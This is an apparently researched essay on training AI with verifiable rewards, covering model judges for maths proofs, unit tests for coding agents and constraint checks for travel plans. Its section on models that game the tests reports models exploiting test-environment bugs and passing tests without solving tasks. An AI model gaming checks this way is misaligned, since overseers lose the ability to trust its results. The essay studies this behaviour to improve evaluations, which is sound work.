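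However, the formula rewards the prover for agreeing with the verifier, so it rewards honesty only when the verifier is right. Suppose the verifier misses a small gap and scores a proof 1. A prover that detects the gap and gives itself 0.5 earns 0.88, while one that overlooks it and gives itself 1 earns 1.00. Training therefore tends to make the prover miss the same errors as the verifier.

As the prover improved, its mistakes became subtler, and the verifier needed new marked examples to keep up. Shao and colleagues gradually automated the marking. The verifier writes several independent critiques of a proof, and the meta-verifier checks each critique that reports an error several times. If it confirms enough of the critiques that give the lowest mark, the proof gets that mark. If it confirms none of the reported errors, the proof gets 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are left out of the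 training data.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human marking. Shao and colleagues say that its marks agreed well with expert judgement, but give no error rate. The procedure takes advantage of the fact that confirming a reported error is easier than finding one. Its weakness is that a proof gets full marks when the models find nothing wrong, so if every critique misses an error, the flawed proof becomes an example of a perfect one.

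### Olympiad results

For the hardest contest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 wrote 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each. It then used the critiques to revise the best proofs, stopping after 16 rounds or once a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians then marked the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and earned partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant.

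These results are good evidence that the model can write valid proofs, because people marked its work. Shao and colleagues also report that it beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems of their own. That comparison is much weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's verifier did the marking and DeepSeekMath-V2 had been trained to score well with it.

Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO, each with 35 points out of 42. DeepMind's model worked entirely in natural language, and Shao and colleagues conclude from its success that models can verify complex proofs. That is a stretch, because the two companies' scores show that their models could write good proofs, but not how the companies rewarded proofs in training or how accurately any model can mark them.

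The Straits Times reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, which owns the social network RedNote, announced in July 2026 that their models had achieved perfect scores at that year's IMO. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well. Xiaohongshu said that the companies received the problems after the human contestants had finished, that nobody could help the models, and that the IMO's organisers marked the solutions.

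Deedy Das, an investor, separately tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported a perfect score for all four. According to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), the organisers marked only the two Chinese entries, while AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude marked the solutions in Das's test. Anthropic also made one of the four models. The models may well have earned their scores, but Das's result is only as reliable as those agents, and is weaker evidence than a perfect score from the IMO's own markers.

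### Verifier's law

These systems illustrate verifier's law, which the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* in July 2025. He argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check.

Many tasks take far longer to do than to check. A sudoku may take half an hour to solve, but a finished grid is easy to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Some tasks take longer to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Developers can sometimes make checking easier by doing part of the work in advance, such as writing an answer key or software tests.

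Wei lists five conditions that make a task suitable for training:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- a check takes only seconds
- many checks can run at the same time
- the result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution
- the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them

Experts who mark written proofs usually agree with each other and are accurate, but they are too slow to mark proofs at scale. A model judge is fast and can mark many proofs at once, but it is less accurate. DeepSeek's method tries to recover some of that accuracy with repeated critiques and a meta-verifier. So how verifiable a task is depends partly on how much work developers put into the verifier.

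Verifier's law is a sensible rule of thumb, though the evidence for it is weaker than the word "law" suggests. Wei points out that AI has solved most of its benchmarks and that they are easy to verify. But researchers tend to choose benchmarks that are easy to mark, and Wei himself doubts that others would become popular, so there are few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. Easy checking is also not enough, since a model learns nothing from problems it never solves. The law allows for this by covering only solvable tasks, but we may not know in advance which tasks those are.

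### How often model markers are wrong

Several groups have compared model judges with human markers. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted subtle errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Experts marked the resulting 48 solutions out of 7. The team measured agreement between models and experts with quadratic weighted kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a difference of four marks counts sixteen times as much as a difference of one.

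The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. They gave the same mark in only 58% of cases, but were within one mark of each other in 85%. The models' agreement with the experts stayed below 0.70, even when they had a correct solution and a marking scheme. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave about 1.4 marks too many on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave about 0.7 too few. The sample is small, and subtle planted errors are probably harder to spot than the typical mistake in a model's own proof.

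Overall pass rates can make a judge look more accurate than it is. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test on university-level proofs, human experts passed 67.7% of the proofs and GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1%. Wrong passes and wrong fails partly cancel out in these totals, so the judge could still disagree with the experts on many individual proofs. *QEDBENCH* also cites tests in which judges accepted over 96% of correct solutions but rejected less than 25% of invalid ones. If a judge accepts 96% of correct answers and 75% of wrong ones, the gap is only about 21 percentage points, and training would be very slow even if the judge's errors were purely random.

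More careful marking gives much better results. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), a model marked each proof eight times and accepted it only if all eight votes were "no error". People who checked 600 cases disagreed with 8.7% of the acceptances and 18.1% of the rejections. Since the model accepted about 42% of all proofs, these figures imply that it accepted roughly 79% of the correct proofs and 7% of the flawed ones. The difference between these two rates, about 0.7, would be good enough for RL if the errors were random.

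The votes don't seem to be independent. If each vote had independently missed half of all flawed proofs, only one flawed proof in 256 would have passed all eight. About one in fourteen did, and people found substantive errors in 7.5% of the proofs with unanimous approval. Some errors are evidently hard for the marker to detect, however many times it checks, so more votes from the same model won't filter them out. A prover trained on its marks could learn to make those errors. Passing 64 of the model's own checks is therefore limited evidence that a proof by DeepSeekMath-V2 is correct.

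Some disagreements between model and human markers aren't the model's mistake. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested a rule that passed a proof only if all three model judges passed it. The rule disagreed with the human marker on 121 of 1,000 proofs, passing 45 that the human had failed and failing 76 that the human had passed. GPT-5.5 then reviewed 40 of these disputes blind and agreed with the human in 22. Another model can't settle who was right, but the near-even split suggests that many cases were borderline. The marking scale also caused some of the disagreements. In 32 of the 45 proofs that the rule passed and the human failed, the human had given 4 or 5 out of 7, but the judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, and a 6 counted as a pass.

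A judge can also find a real error and still give a mark that people wouldn't. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed on the quality of students' solutions in 87% of cases, while the graduate assistants agreed with a model in 67%. The model often identified a real mistake but deducted more for it than they did. It also sometimes gave lower marks to solutions that differed greatly from the instructor's approach. In RL, that tendency would lower the reward for unusual but valid proofs and steer the prover towards standard methods.

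### Marking proofs that a model could not write

If checking is easier than solving, a model should be able to mark proofs that it couldn't have written. This is more plausible for finding errors than for certifying that there are none. A judge needs to find only one bad step to reject a proof, and others can confirm the error by looking at that step, but to accept a proof the judge has to be right about every step.

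DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that a model can find errors it can't repair. Shao and colleagues report that when it didn't fully solve a contest problem, it typically identified the genuine faults in its own proof.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested whether such judgements are good enough to train on by training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on problems without an answer key, with a model judge's scores as the reward. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own attempts, its average on five mathematics competitions rose from 35.2% to 38.8%, so a model can learn something from its own marking. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the average reached 41.9%, or 43.4% if the larger model was first trained to judge the smaller one's answers. Giving a similarly trained judge the answer key didn't raise the average further. But a judge nearly twenty times the size of the model it marks can presumably solve many of the problems itself,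 so this experiment doesn't show that a model can reliably mark work beyond its own ability.

The answer key mattered more in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), which trained a model on 1,758 problems that it had solved in at most three of eight attempts. Given a correct and an incorrect solution to a hard problem, the judge rated the correct one higher about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on the judge's ratings without the answer key improved the model, but less than training with the key.

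Ospanov and colleagues came closest to testing a judge on its own. When they took away the correct solution and the marking scheme, the best model's agreement with the experts was only 0.53. Without that material, a judge has to work out what a valid proof would need as well as mark the attempt. But some smaller models did better without it, apparently because they couldn't follow the correct solution.

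Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by training on problems with known solutions. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its judge, GLM-5.2, a correct solution and asks for the earliest step that contains an error. The instructions include rules for proofs whose approach differs from that solution's and for text meant to manipulate the judge. A new theorem comes with no such solution, so anyone who uses a model to check OpenAI's manuscripts that don't yet have Lean proofs has to rely on the judge in the setting where Ospanov and colleagues found it least accurate.

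## Software that passes its tests but is not what was wanted

A developer who trains a model to write software can check each attempt by running the code instead of having someone read it. But this checks only what the code does, and only in the cases somebody thought to test. Maintainers also want code that is readable, documented and consistent with the style of the rest of the project. And tests can reject working code because it differs from the solution their author had in mind.

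### How tests become a reward

A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. For a function that reverses words, one test might check that "stop" comes out as "pots". A task usually has several tests, and there are two common ways of turning their results into a reward. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the reward is 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise. The alternative is to reward the share of tests passed:

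reward = tests passed ÷ number of tests

A program that passes eight tests out of ten gets 0 under the first rule and 0.8 under the second.

Rewarding the share of tests passed looks useful for hard problems. When no attempt in a group passes every test, the all-or-nothing reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from, but the share still usually differs between attempts, so GRPO can learn which did better. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rewards on programming puzzles and kept everything else the same. Rewarding the share sped up early training in the main experiment but gave no reliable gain by the end. One model solved 40.9% of new problems at the first attempt after training with the share and 40.6% with the all-or-nothing reward. For another model, the figures were 44.2% and 46.4%.

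A program can pass most of its tests and still be far from correct, so rewarding programs for the share of tests passed can favour the wrong attempt. One puzzle was to compute, for each position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers. An attempt that relied on dividing enormous numbers passed 84% of the tests but was too slow for the rest, and only a different method would have fixed it. Another attempt was closer to the right method but contained a mistake and passed fewer tests, so it earned a lower reward. Li and colleagues had a model classify the failed attempts at 392 problems where no attempt had passed every test. On 225 of those problems, the reward reinforced at least one program that needed a different method and discouraged at least one that needed only a small repair.

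Larger tasks come from real projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Someone describes a problem in a post called an issue, and a programmer proposes a change to the code, called a pull request. The project's maintainers decide whether to merge the change, which makes it part of the project. SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, turns this history into tasks. The model gets the issue and the old code and must write its own change, which is checked with two sets of tests that the model can't see. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, so they catch changes that break something else. The model's change must pass every test in both sets. Training collections such as SWE-Gym work the same way and use the result as the reward.

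### A change that works but isn't finished

*Research Update* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes a change that passed every test but wasn't good enough to merge. The task was to write a function for stdlib, a large JavaScript library. The function returns part of a text, counting characters as a reader sees them. A family emoji looks like one character, but the computer stores it as several, and JavaScript's usual method can split it. In one test, the text is a flower emoji, a family of four and a pointing hand. Positions count from 0, so the slice from 1 to 2 has to return the whole family.

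The person who made the original change had written 26 tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, wrote a function without seeing the tests, and it passed all of them. METR considered it functionally equivalent to the human version. The function would have earned the full reward under either rule.

METR nevertheless found four kinds of fault. The model hadn't written adequate tests of its own, its documentation fell short of the project's standards, and its code had problems with formatting or similar conventions. The code was also longer than necessary, partly because the model had written new code to count characters when the library already had a function for that. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these faults.

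None of these faults changes what the function returns, so more tests of the function wouldn't have caught them. Other automatic checks could catch some of them. A program called a linter can check formatting, and a developer could run the model's own tests on deliberately broken code to see whether those tests fail. But it takes judgement to say whether documentation would help a reader or whether code is needlessly long.

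### What maintainers would merge

METR compared automatic scoring with human review on 18 tasks from two projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts. METR then reviewed 15 attempts by hand, each at a different task, and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the human-written tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function that the human-written tests had missed. METR roughly estimated that a person would have needed 26 minutes on average to finish each of the four. The sample is very small, METR's staff made the judgements instead of the projects' maintainers, and both projects have high standards.

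In a larger follow-up study, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three projects review 296 changes by five AI models. Most of the changes had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that software engineers had screened for faulty tasks. The maintainers weren't told who had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. Some rejections therefore reflect changing standards or differences of taste.

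METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on automatic tests. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge. Some were just untidy, but others failed to solve the problem or broke other code, both of which the tests were supposed to detect.

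METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The models had one attempt each, while a human programmer would normally get comments and revise. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later ones may do better. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made acceptance easier.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that maintainers had merged 71% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on GitHub. This higher rate doesn't contradict METR's result, because people choose which tasks to give an agent and can ask for corrections before they merge, and many projects have looser standards. A rejection isn't always the agent's fault. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an analysis in which only 35.7% of agents' rejected pull requests were clear failures by the agent. Merge decisions cover more of what people want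 than tests do, but they would be a noisy reward.

### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each one, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of the audited problems.

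In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was to make pylint, a program that checks Python code, use type information in its diagrams. The tests tried to load a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. A model could solve the problem correctly and still fail because it gave its function another name.

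In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for. One task came from a pull request that fixed three issues in a mathematics library, but the description covered only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because a strong model kept failing them. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. METR's maintainers reviewed a few changes that had failed the tests and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a change on only 1 of 27 issues. That sample was small and not random, but the two results are compatible if faulty tests are concentrated among the problems that models fail.

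A model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. In one of them, its reasoning included a parameter from a later version of the software. The tests required this parameter, but the description didn't explicitly ask for it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

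OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers found 249 (34.1%). Most of the fault types made tasks unfairly hard, but some tests covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete solutions could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

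### How both errors affect training

A test that requires a name the task never specified rejects correct code, which lowers t, the probability that the verifier accepts a correct answer. A test that leaves out an important case raises f, the probability that the verifier accepts an incorrect answer. Both flaws shrink the gap t − f, which determines the strength of the training signal when errors are random.

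Audits rarely directly measure t, the share of correct solutions that pass the tests, or f, the share of wrong solutions that pass. Some count the tasks with a faulty test, but a faulty test may still accept many correct solutions. Others count the wrong solutions among those that passed, which depends on how many solutions were correct as well as on t and f. Suppose a model writes 40 correct and 60 wrong changes, and the tests have t = 0.9 and f = 0.2. They accept 36 correct changes and 12 wrong ones, so a quarter of the accepted changes are wrong. If only 10 of the 100 changes were correct and t stayed the same, f would have to be about 0.03 for a quarter of the accepted changes to be wrong.

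Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, checked SWE-Gym for tests that reject correct fixes and tests that accept wrong ones. Two families of AI models examined each condition the tests imposed on a fix. If a condition seemed unfair, a model wrote a different, reasonable fix and ran the tests to see whether it was rejected. By this standard, 55% of the 2,001 tasks had a test that rejects correct fixes. This figure may be somewhat too high, because when two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect conditions, both agreed with the models on only 33. Even on tasks that survived the audit, at least 26% of a small model's changes that passed the tests were wrong.

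Tests that reject correct fixes can make a task look harder than it is. In a training sample, 74% of the tasks that the small model never solved had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Flawed tasks that the model never solves mostly waste computing, but those it sometimes solves do more harm, because the reward then depends on whether a correct fix happens to match an unstated detail. Flawed tasks that it sometimes solved supplied about a fifth of the groups of attempts that changed the model.

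Zhang and colleagues then trained the model on 512 original tasks and, separately, on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. The audited set raised the model's score by 2.4 points more than the original set did on SWE-bench Verified, and by 2.7 points more on SWE-bench Pro, averaged over three runs. Replacing the never-solved tasks in the original set with easier ones, a common shortcut, gave no such gain, so a developer can't find unfair tests from pass rates alone.

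False acceptances had little effect in a separate experiment. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on short Python exercises with either the original tests, about three per exercise, or a newer set of about 105 per exercise. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points. Nearly half of the rewards that the newer tests would have prevented went to code that was definitely wrong. Yet on new exercises, the main model scored 0.2 points lower after training with the original tests than with the newer ones, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

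These errors weren't random, since a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. But the model already wrote these wrong programs before training, and they didn't become more common during it. Each probably passed the tests for only one exercise, so there was no general trick to learn. Training lasted only 400 steps, and a stronger model trained for longer might find one.

### Models that game the tests

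Some models do find general tricks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR (2026) couldn't reliably estimate its 50% time horizon. That is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task as intended.

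METR usually counts attempts in which it detects cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because this removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures robust. The detected cheating rate was the highest for any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup, although the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

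METR was testing a finished model, so the cheating earned no reward and did not change the model. In training, an undetected cheat would be reinforced just as an honest solution would. A cheat that works on many tasks would do far more damage than a wrong program that happens to pass one exercise.

It is unclear whether better models will cheat less. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and stronger models generally cheated more. *SpecBench* (2026) compared models' scores on visible and hidden tests, and found a smaller gap for more capable models. The results probably differ because a capable model can often pass the visible tests in *SpecBench* honestly, which is impossible in *ImpossibleBench*. The gap in *SpecBench* also tended to grow with the size of the program. The gap measures cheating only indirectly, though, since an honest program may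 also have bugs that the visible tests miss.

### Stricter tests, hidden tests and added review

Hiding the tests makes it harder for a model to write code that satisfies only them, but it doesn't stop other shortcuts. In METR's first comparison, the agent sometimes found the human solution online, and METR had to discard those runs. Hidden tests also make vague requests harder to satisfy, because the model can't look up a name that the tests require but the issue omits.

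Several layers of checks can prevent cheating from earning a reward. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, found attempts to game the checks on 15 of 20 audited tasks, but none of these attempts earned any reward. This result is encouraging, but it covers only the attempts that the auditors recognised.

Adding stricter tests is hard because they can also reject correct solutions. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a model write tests to block wrong solutions, but 61.9% of the new tests also rejected the project's own correct fix. These tests would have lowered both f and t. Running each new test on the correct fix first removes the ones that reject it, but those that remain may still reject a different correct fix.

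Rajan also measured how a test suite's apparent quality depends on the model trying to exploit it. When Claude Sonnet 4 tried to pass the tests without properly solving the task, it succeeded on 22% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 58%. Success meant that the code behaved differently from the correct fix on at least one input, which isn't always a fault. Engineers spent 404 hours correcting or removing 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, but Rajan still found wrong solutions that passed the tests on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version.

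Stricter tests have so far made scores more accurate, but they have not clearly improved the models trained on them. Zhang and colleagues added tests that caught a quarter of the known wrong solutions the original tests had accepted, and the trained model's score on new tasks did not detectably change. They cite another project, Arctic-SWE, which reported gains from stronger tests, but only in single training runs. Stricter tests may matter more for larger models that actively look for weaknesses in the tests.

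A model reviewer could assess readability and documentation, which tests don't measure. METR considers it an open question whether such reviews are good enough to train on. They are unreliable for some questions about behaviour that can be settled by running the code. Rajan discarded any new test that failed the correct fix, then asked a model whether the remaining tests would block particular wrong solutions. Of the model's 42 yes answers that a run could check, 16 were wrong. Tests are therefore a better way to check what code does, and a model reviewer is more useful for what tests can't measure. Using its reviews as a reward adds another verifier that a model can learn to exploit.

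A clearer request may be the best remedy for false rejections. Zhang and colleagues tried to fix flawed tasks by adding the missing requirement to the issue without giving away the solution, almost always leaving the tests unchanged. This worked in 184 of 588 attempts. On one task, adding one sentence raised the model's successes from zero to seven in eight tries.

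## Itineraries when every wish is written down

A trip becomes checkable if somebody turns the traveller's wishes into a list of conditions, such as a total cost below $1,900 and no flights. A program can then look up the price of each hotel, add up the total and check the plan for flights. Small models trained on such checks have become better at passing them than much larger general-purpose models, and a conventional solver does better still. But a holiday plan, like software, can pass every check and still disappoint the person who asked for it.

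### A travel agency in a database

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark that most of this research uses. It has a closed database of nearly four million records, including 3.8 million flights, 9,552 restaurants, 5,303 attractions and 5,064 places to stay. A model searches the database with six tools and then writes a day-by-day plan. The records never change, so every model gets the same prices, and a program can check whether a hotel in the plan exists. Searches are free and fast, which matters for RL because each attempt may need a dozen of them.

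The benchmark contains 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days in the United States. Xie and colleagues first chose the cities, dates and constraints for each trip, then had GPT-4 turn these into a request in ordinary language. The request can therefore state everything the trip must satisfy, whereas a real traveller starts with a rough idea of a good trip and puts only some of it into words. Graduate students worked out a plan for each request, taking about 12 minutes on average, to make sure that at least one plan satisfied it. The researchers reset each budget to match the cost of that plan, because a generous budget would have made the task too easy.

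The wishes stated in a request are its hard constraints. They can cover the budget, the type of room, house rules such as whether pets are allowed, the cuisine and the means of transport. A plan must also satisfy eight commonsense constraints, which apply to every trip and which the request doesn't mention:

- everything in the plan exists in the database
- nothing essential is missing, such as a bed for the night
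- each day's activities are in that day's city
- the route between cities is reasonable
- no restaurant appears twice
- no attraction appears twice
- the means of transport don't conflict, as flying out and driving one's own car back would
- each stay is at least as long as the minimum the accommodation sets

A plan passes only if it meets every constraint that applies to it. In 2024, Xie and colleagues gave five models search tools and tested them on 1,000 requests. GPT-4-Turbo passed on 0.6% of the requests, and the other four models passed on none. When the researchers chose the cities and supplied all the necessary information, GPT-4-Turbo's pass rate rose to only 4.4%. In that setting, it met 80.6% of the individual commonsense constraints, but only 15.2% of its plans met all of them.

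### Partial credit for a plan

An all-or-nothing pass is a sensible test of a finished plan, since a trip with no bed on the third night isn't much use. It makes a poor reward for a model that almost never passes. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Planner-R1*, trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with GRPO and compared rewards that gave different amounts of partial credit. (The numbers in the models' names are their parameters in billions.) The general formula was:

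reward = format × (λ₁ × commonsense share + λ₂ × stated share + λ₃ × all commonsense + λ₄ × all stated + λ₅ × full pass)

The first factor is 1 if the plan follows a fixed data format, with fields for the city, transport, meals and so on for each day, and 0 otherwise, so a badly formatted plan gets no reward, however good the trip. The two shares are the fractions of commonsense and stated constraints that the plan meets. The last three terms are 1 if the plan meets all the commonsense constraints, all the stated ones, and both, respectively, and 0 otherwise. Setting all five weights, the λs, to 1 gives a dense reward, with credit for each constraint. Setting λ₅ to 1 and the rest to 0 rewards only plans that meet every constraint.

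Suppose a traveller states four wishes: a budget of $1,900, a private room, some Mexican food and no flights. The model writes a correctly formatted plan that meets all eight commonsense constraints and three of the wishes but costs $2,000. Its dense reward is

1 × (8/8 + 3/4 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 2.75

out of a possible 5. If the model is rewarded only for a full pass, the same plan earns 0, exactly as much as a blank page.

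Suppose the other seven attempts in the group also break the budget, and each repeats a restaurant. Each of the seven gets a dense reward of 7/8 + 3/4 = 1.625. GRPO gives the better plan an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, the same values as for one correct maths answer among eight. The model learns to stop repeating restaurants even though no plan has passed. With the full-pass reward, all eight attempts earn 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

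Partial credit can also favour a style of planning that always fails over one that sometimes passes. Suppose one style always produces the $2,000 plan, while a more thorough style passes half the time and otherwise runs out of steps before delivering a plan. The thorough style averages 2.5 under the dense reward, less than the other's 2.75, but the full-pass reward favours it by 0.5 to 0. Zhu and colleagues say that all their weightings have the same best policy, which is right for a model that can pass every time. If a weaker model can manage only near misses or occasional successes, the weights affect which it learns.

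Some constraints are also more informative than others. Under this reward, a plan one dollar over budget is penalized as much as one a thousand dollars over, so the model gets no credit for moving closer to the limit.

### Which models needed partial credit

Zhu and colleagues had only 225 requests outside the test set. They used 180 for training and 45 for validation, and ran each version of the training five times. They also tried a curriculum, which began with the dense reward, then moved to credit only for meeting whole categories of constraints, and ended with the full-pass reward. After 500 steps, the average pass rates on the 1,000 test requests were:

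| Reward | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, all five terms | 39.9% | 42.3% |
| Whole categories and full pass | 13.3% | 44.1% |
| Full pass only | 0.0% | 44.3% |
| Curriculum | 27.1% | 47.0% |

All five runs of the 8B model collapsed under the full-pass reward, and three of five collapsed under the category reward. The 32B model passed more than 42% of the time with every reward, but its results varied so much between runs that the differences between rewards could easily be due to chance.

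The models' starting points probably explain much of this. Before training, the 32B model passed on 0.6% of the test requests. At that rate, about 5% of groups of eight attempts would include a pass, and with 16 requests per step, the model could learn from roughly every other step. The untrained 8B model delivered no valid plans on the test. It must have produced some during training, when its choices are more random, because otherwise training with the dense reward would have failed too, but full passes were evidently too rare to learn from.

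In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) first trained their models to imitate 1,198 successful attempts by a stronger model, then applied RL. The imitation raised the pass rate of their smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, from zero to 6.9%. At that rate, about 44% of groups of eight attempts would include a pass if every request were equally hard. RL with a reward for full passes alone then took the model to 33.8%, slightly above the 33.1% it reached with a dense reward. A model less than a fifth the size of Qwen3-8B therefore learned from the reward under which Qwen3-8B had collapsed. The models and training data differed, but the comparison suggests that a small model needs either partial credit or a few examples to get started, and may not need both.

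Wu and colleagues' results weakly support their conclusion that rewarding only full passes isn't good enough. They point out that this reward never gave the best result at any of their three model sizes, but the gaps were small. For their 7B model, the dense reward gave 62.8% and the full-pass reward 60.9%, and the other two rewards did worse than both. A two-point difference on 1,000 requests is within the range of chance, and Zhu and colleagues' runs of the same method often differed by more.

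The difficulty of the training requests made a larger difference. Wu and colleagues trained a 3B model on 1,000 requests that were all easy, all hard or mixed, using a curriculum that moved from dense rewards to a reward for full passes. The model passed on 45.3% of the test requests after training on easy ones, 25.9% after hard ones and 49.9% after the mixture. Hard requests combine several constraints, so the model rarely satisfied them all and seldom earned the reward for a full pass.

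These results also help explain why partial credit made little lasting difference for the programming puzzles that Li and colleagues studied. Partial credit is most useful when a model has almost no complete successes to learn from. It is also more useful when a partly correct answer is easy to improve. Replacing a repeated restaurant usually leaves the rest of a trip intact, whereas a program that is too slow may need a different method altogether. The budget is an exception because every booking affects it.

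### Rules the request never mentions

Zhu and colleagues then extended training to 2,000 steps for the 32B model and 3,000 for the 8B model. The 32B model averaged 56.9% and the 8B model 56.4%, while GPT-5, with no special training for the task, passed on 21.2%. The smaller model also needed far less computing to get within a tenth of the larger one's best score.

The comparison with GPT-5 favours the trained models less than the totals suggest. GPT-5 met all the stated wishes on 71.1% of the requests, compared with 55.1% for the 32B model after 500 steps with the curriculum. GPT-5 lost mainly on the commonsense constraints, all of which it met on only 23.4% of the requests, compared with 78.5% for the trained model. Nobody had told GPT-5 these rules, while the trained model had learned them from its rewards.

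Some of GPT-5's failures were real planning errors. Zhu and colleagues found that it invented hotels, booked stays shorter than the minimum and sometimes left out the journey home. It also chose the same restaurant more than once, which many travellers wouldn't mind. The benchmark's checker uses a full set of written requirements, but the model is given only some of them. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people may define common sense differently and that the rules reflect their own consensus. A model trained on these rules learns that consensus as well as how to plan a trip.

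### Higher scores in 2026

In March 2026, Wu and colleagues reported a score of 62.8%, which is higher than Planner-R1's and came from a smaller model. They created more than 10,000 new requests and used about 1,000 of them for RL. Kimi-K2.5, a much larger model without this training, had a pass rate of 11.8% on the test requests.

In the same month, *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) reported 52.65% with a system in which a coordinator divides the trip into days and several copies of the same 8B model plan them in parallel. A conventional program keeps a shared record of spending and bookings, and rejects any choice that would break the budget or use the same venue twice. If a day can't be planned within its limits, the coordinator tries another division. Bui and colleagues call their result a new record, although Planner-R1 had already reported 56.9%. More convincingly, their system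 beat one that planned the days in sequence by 8.67 points, with the same model, training and tools. Their reward also subtracts a penalty that grows with the overspend, so a plan slightly over budget can score better than one far over it.

A model that passes TravelPlanner may still fail on other trips with stated constraints. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, January 2026) introduced a harder set of travel and shopping tasks, in which a model has to find missing information and make the best use of limited time and money, and reported that even leading models struggled with them.

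### Handing the plan to a solver

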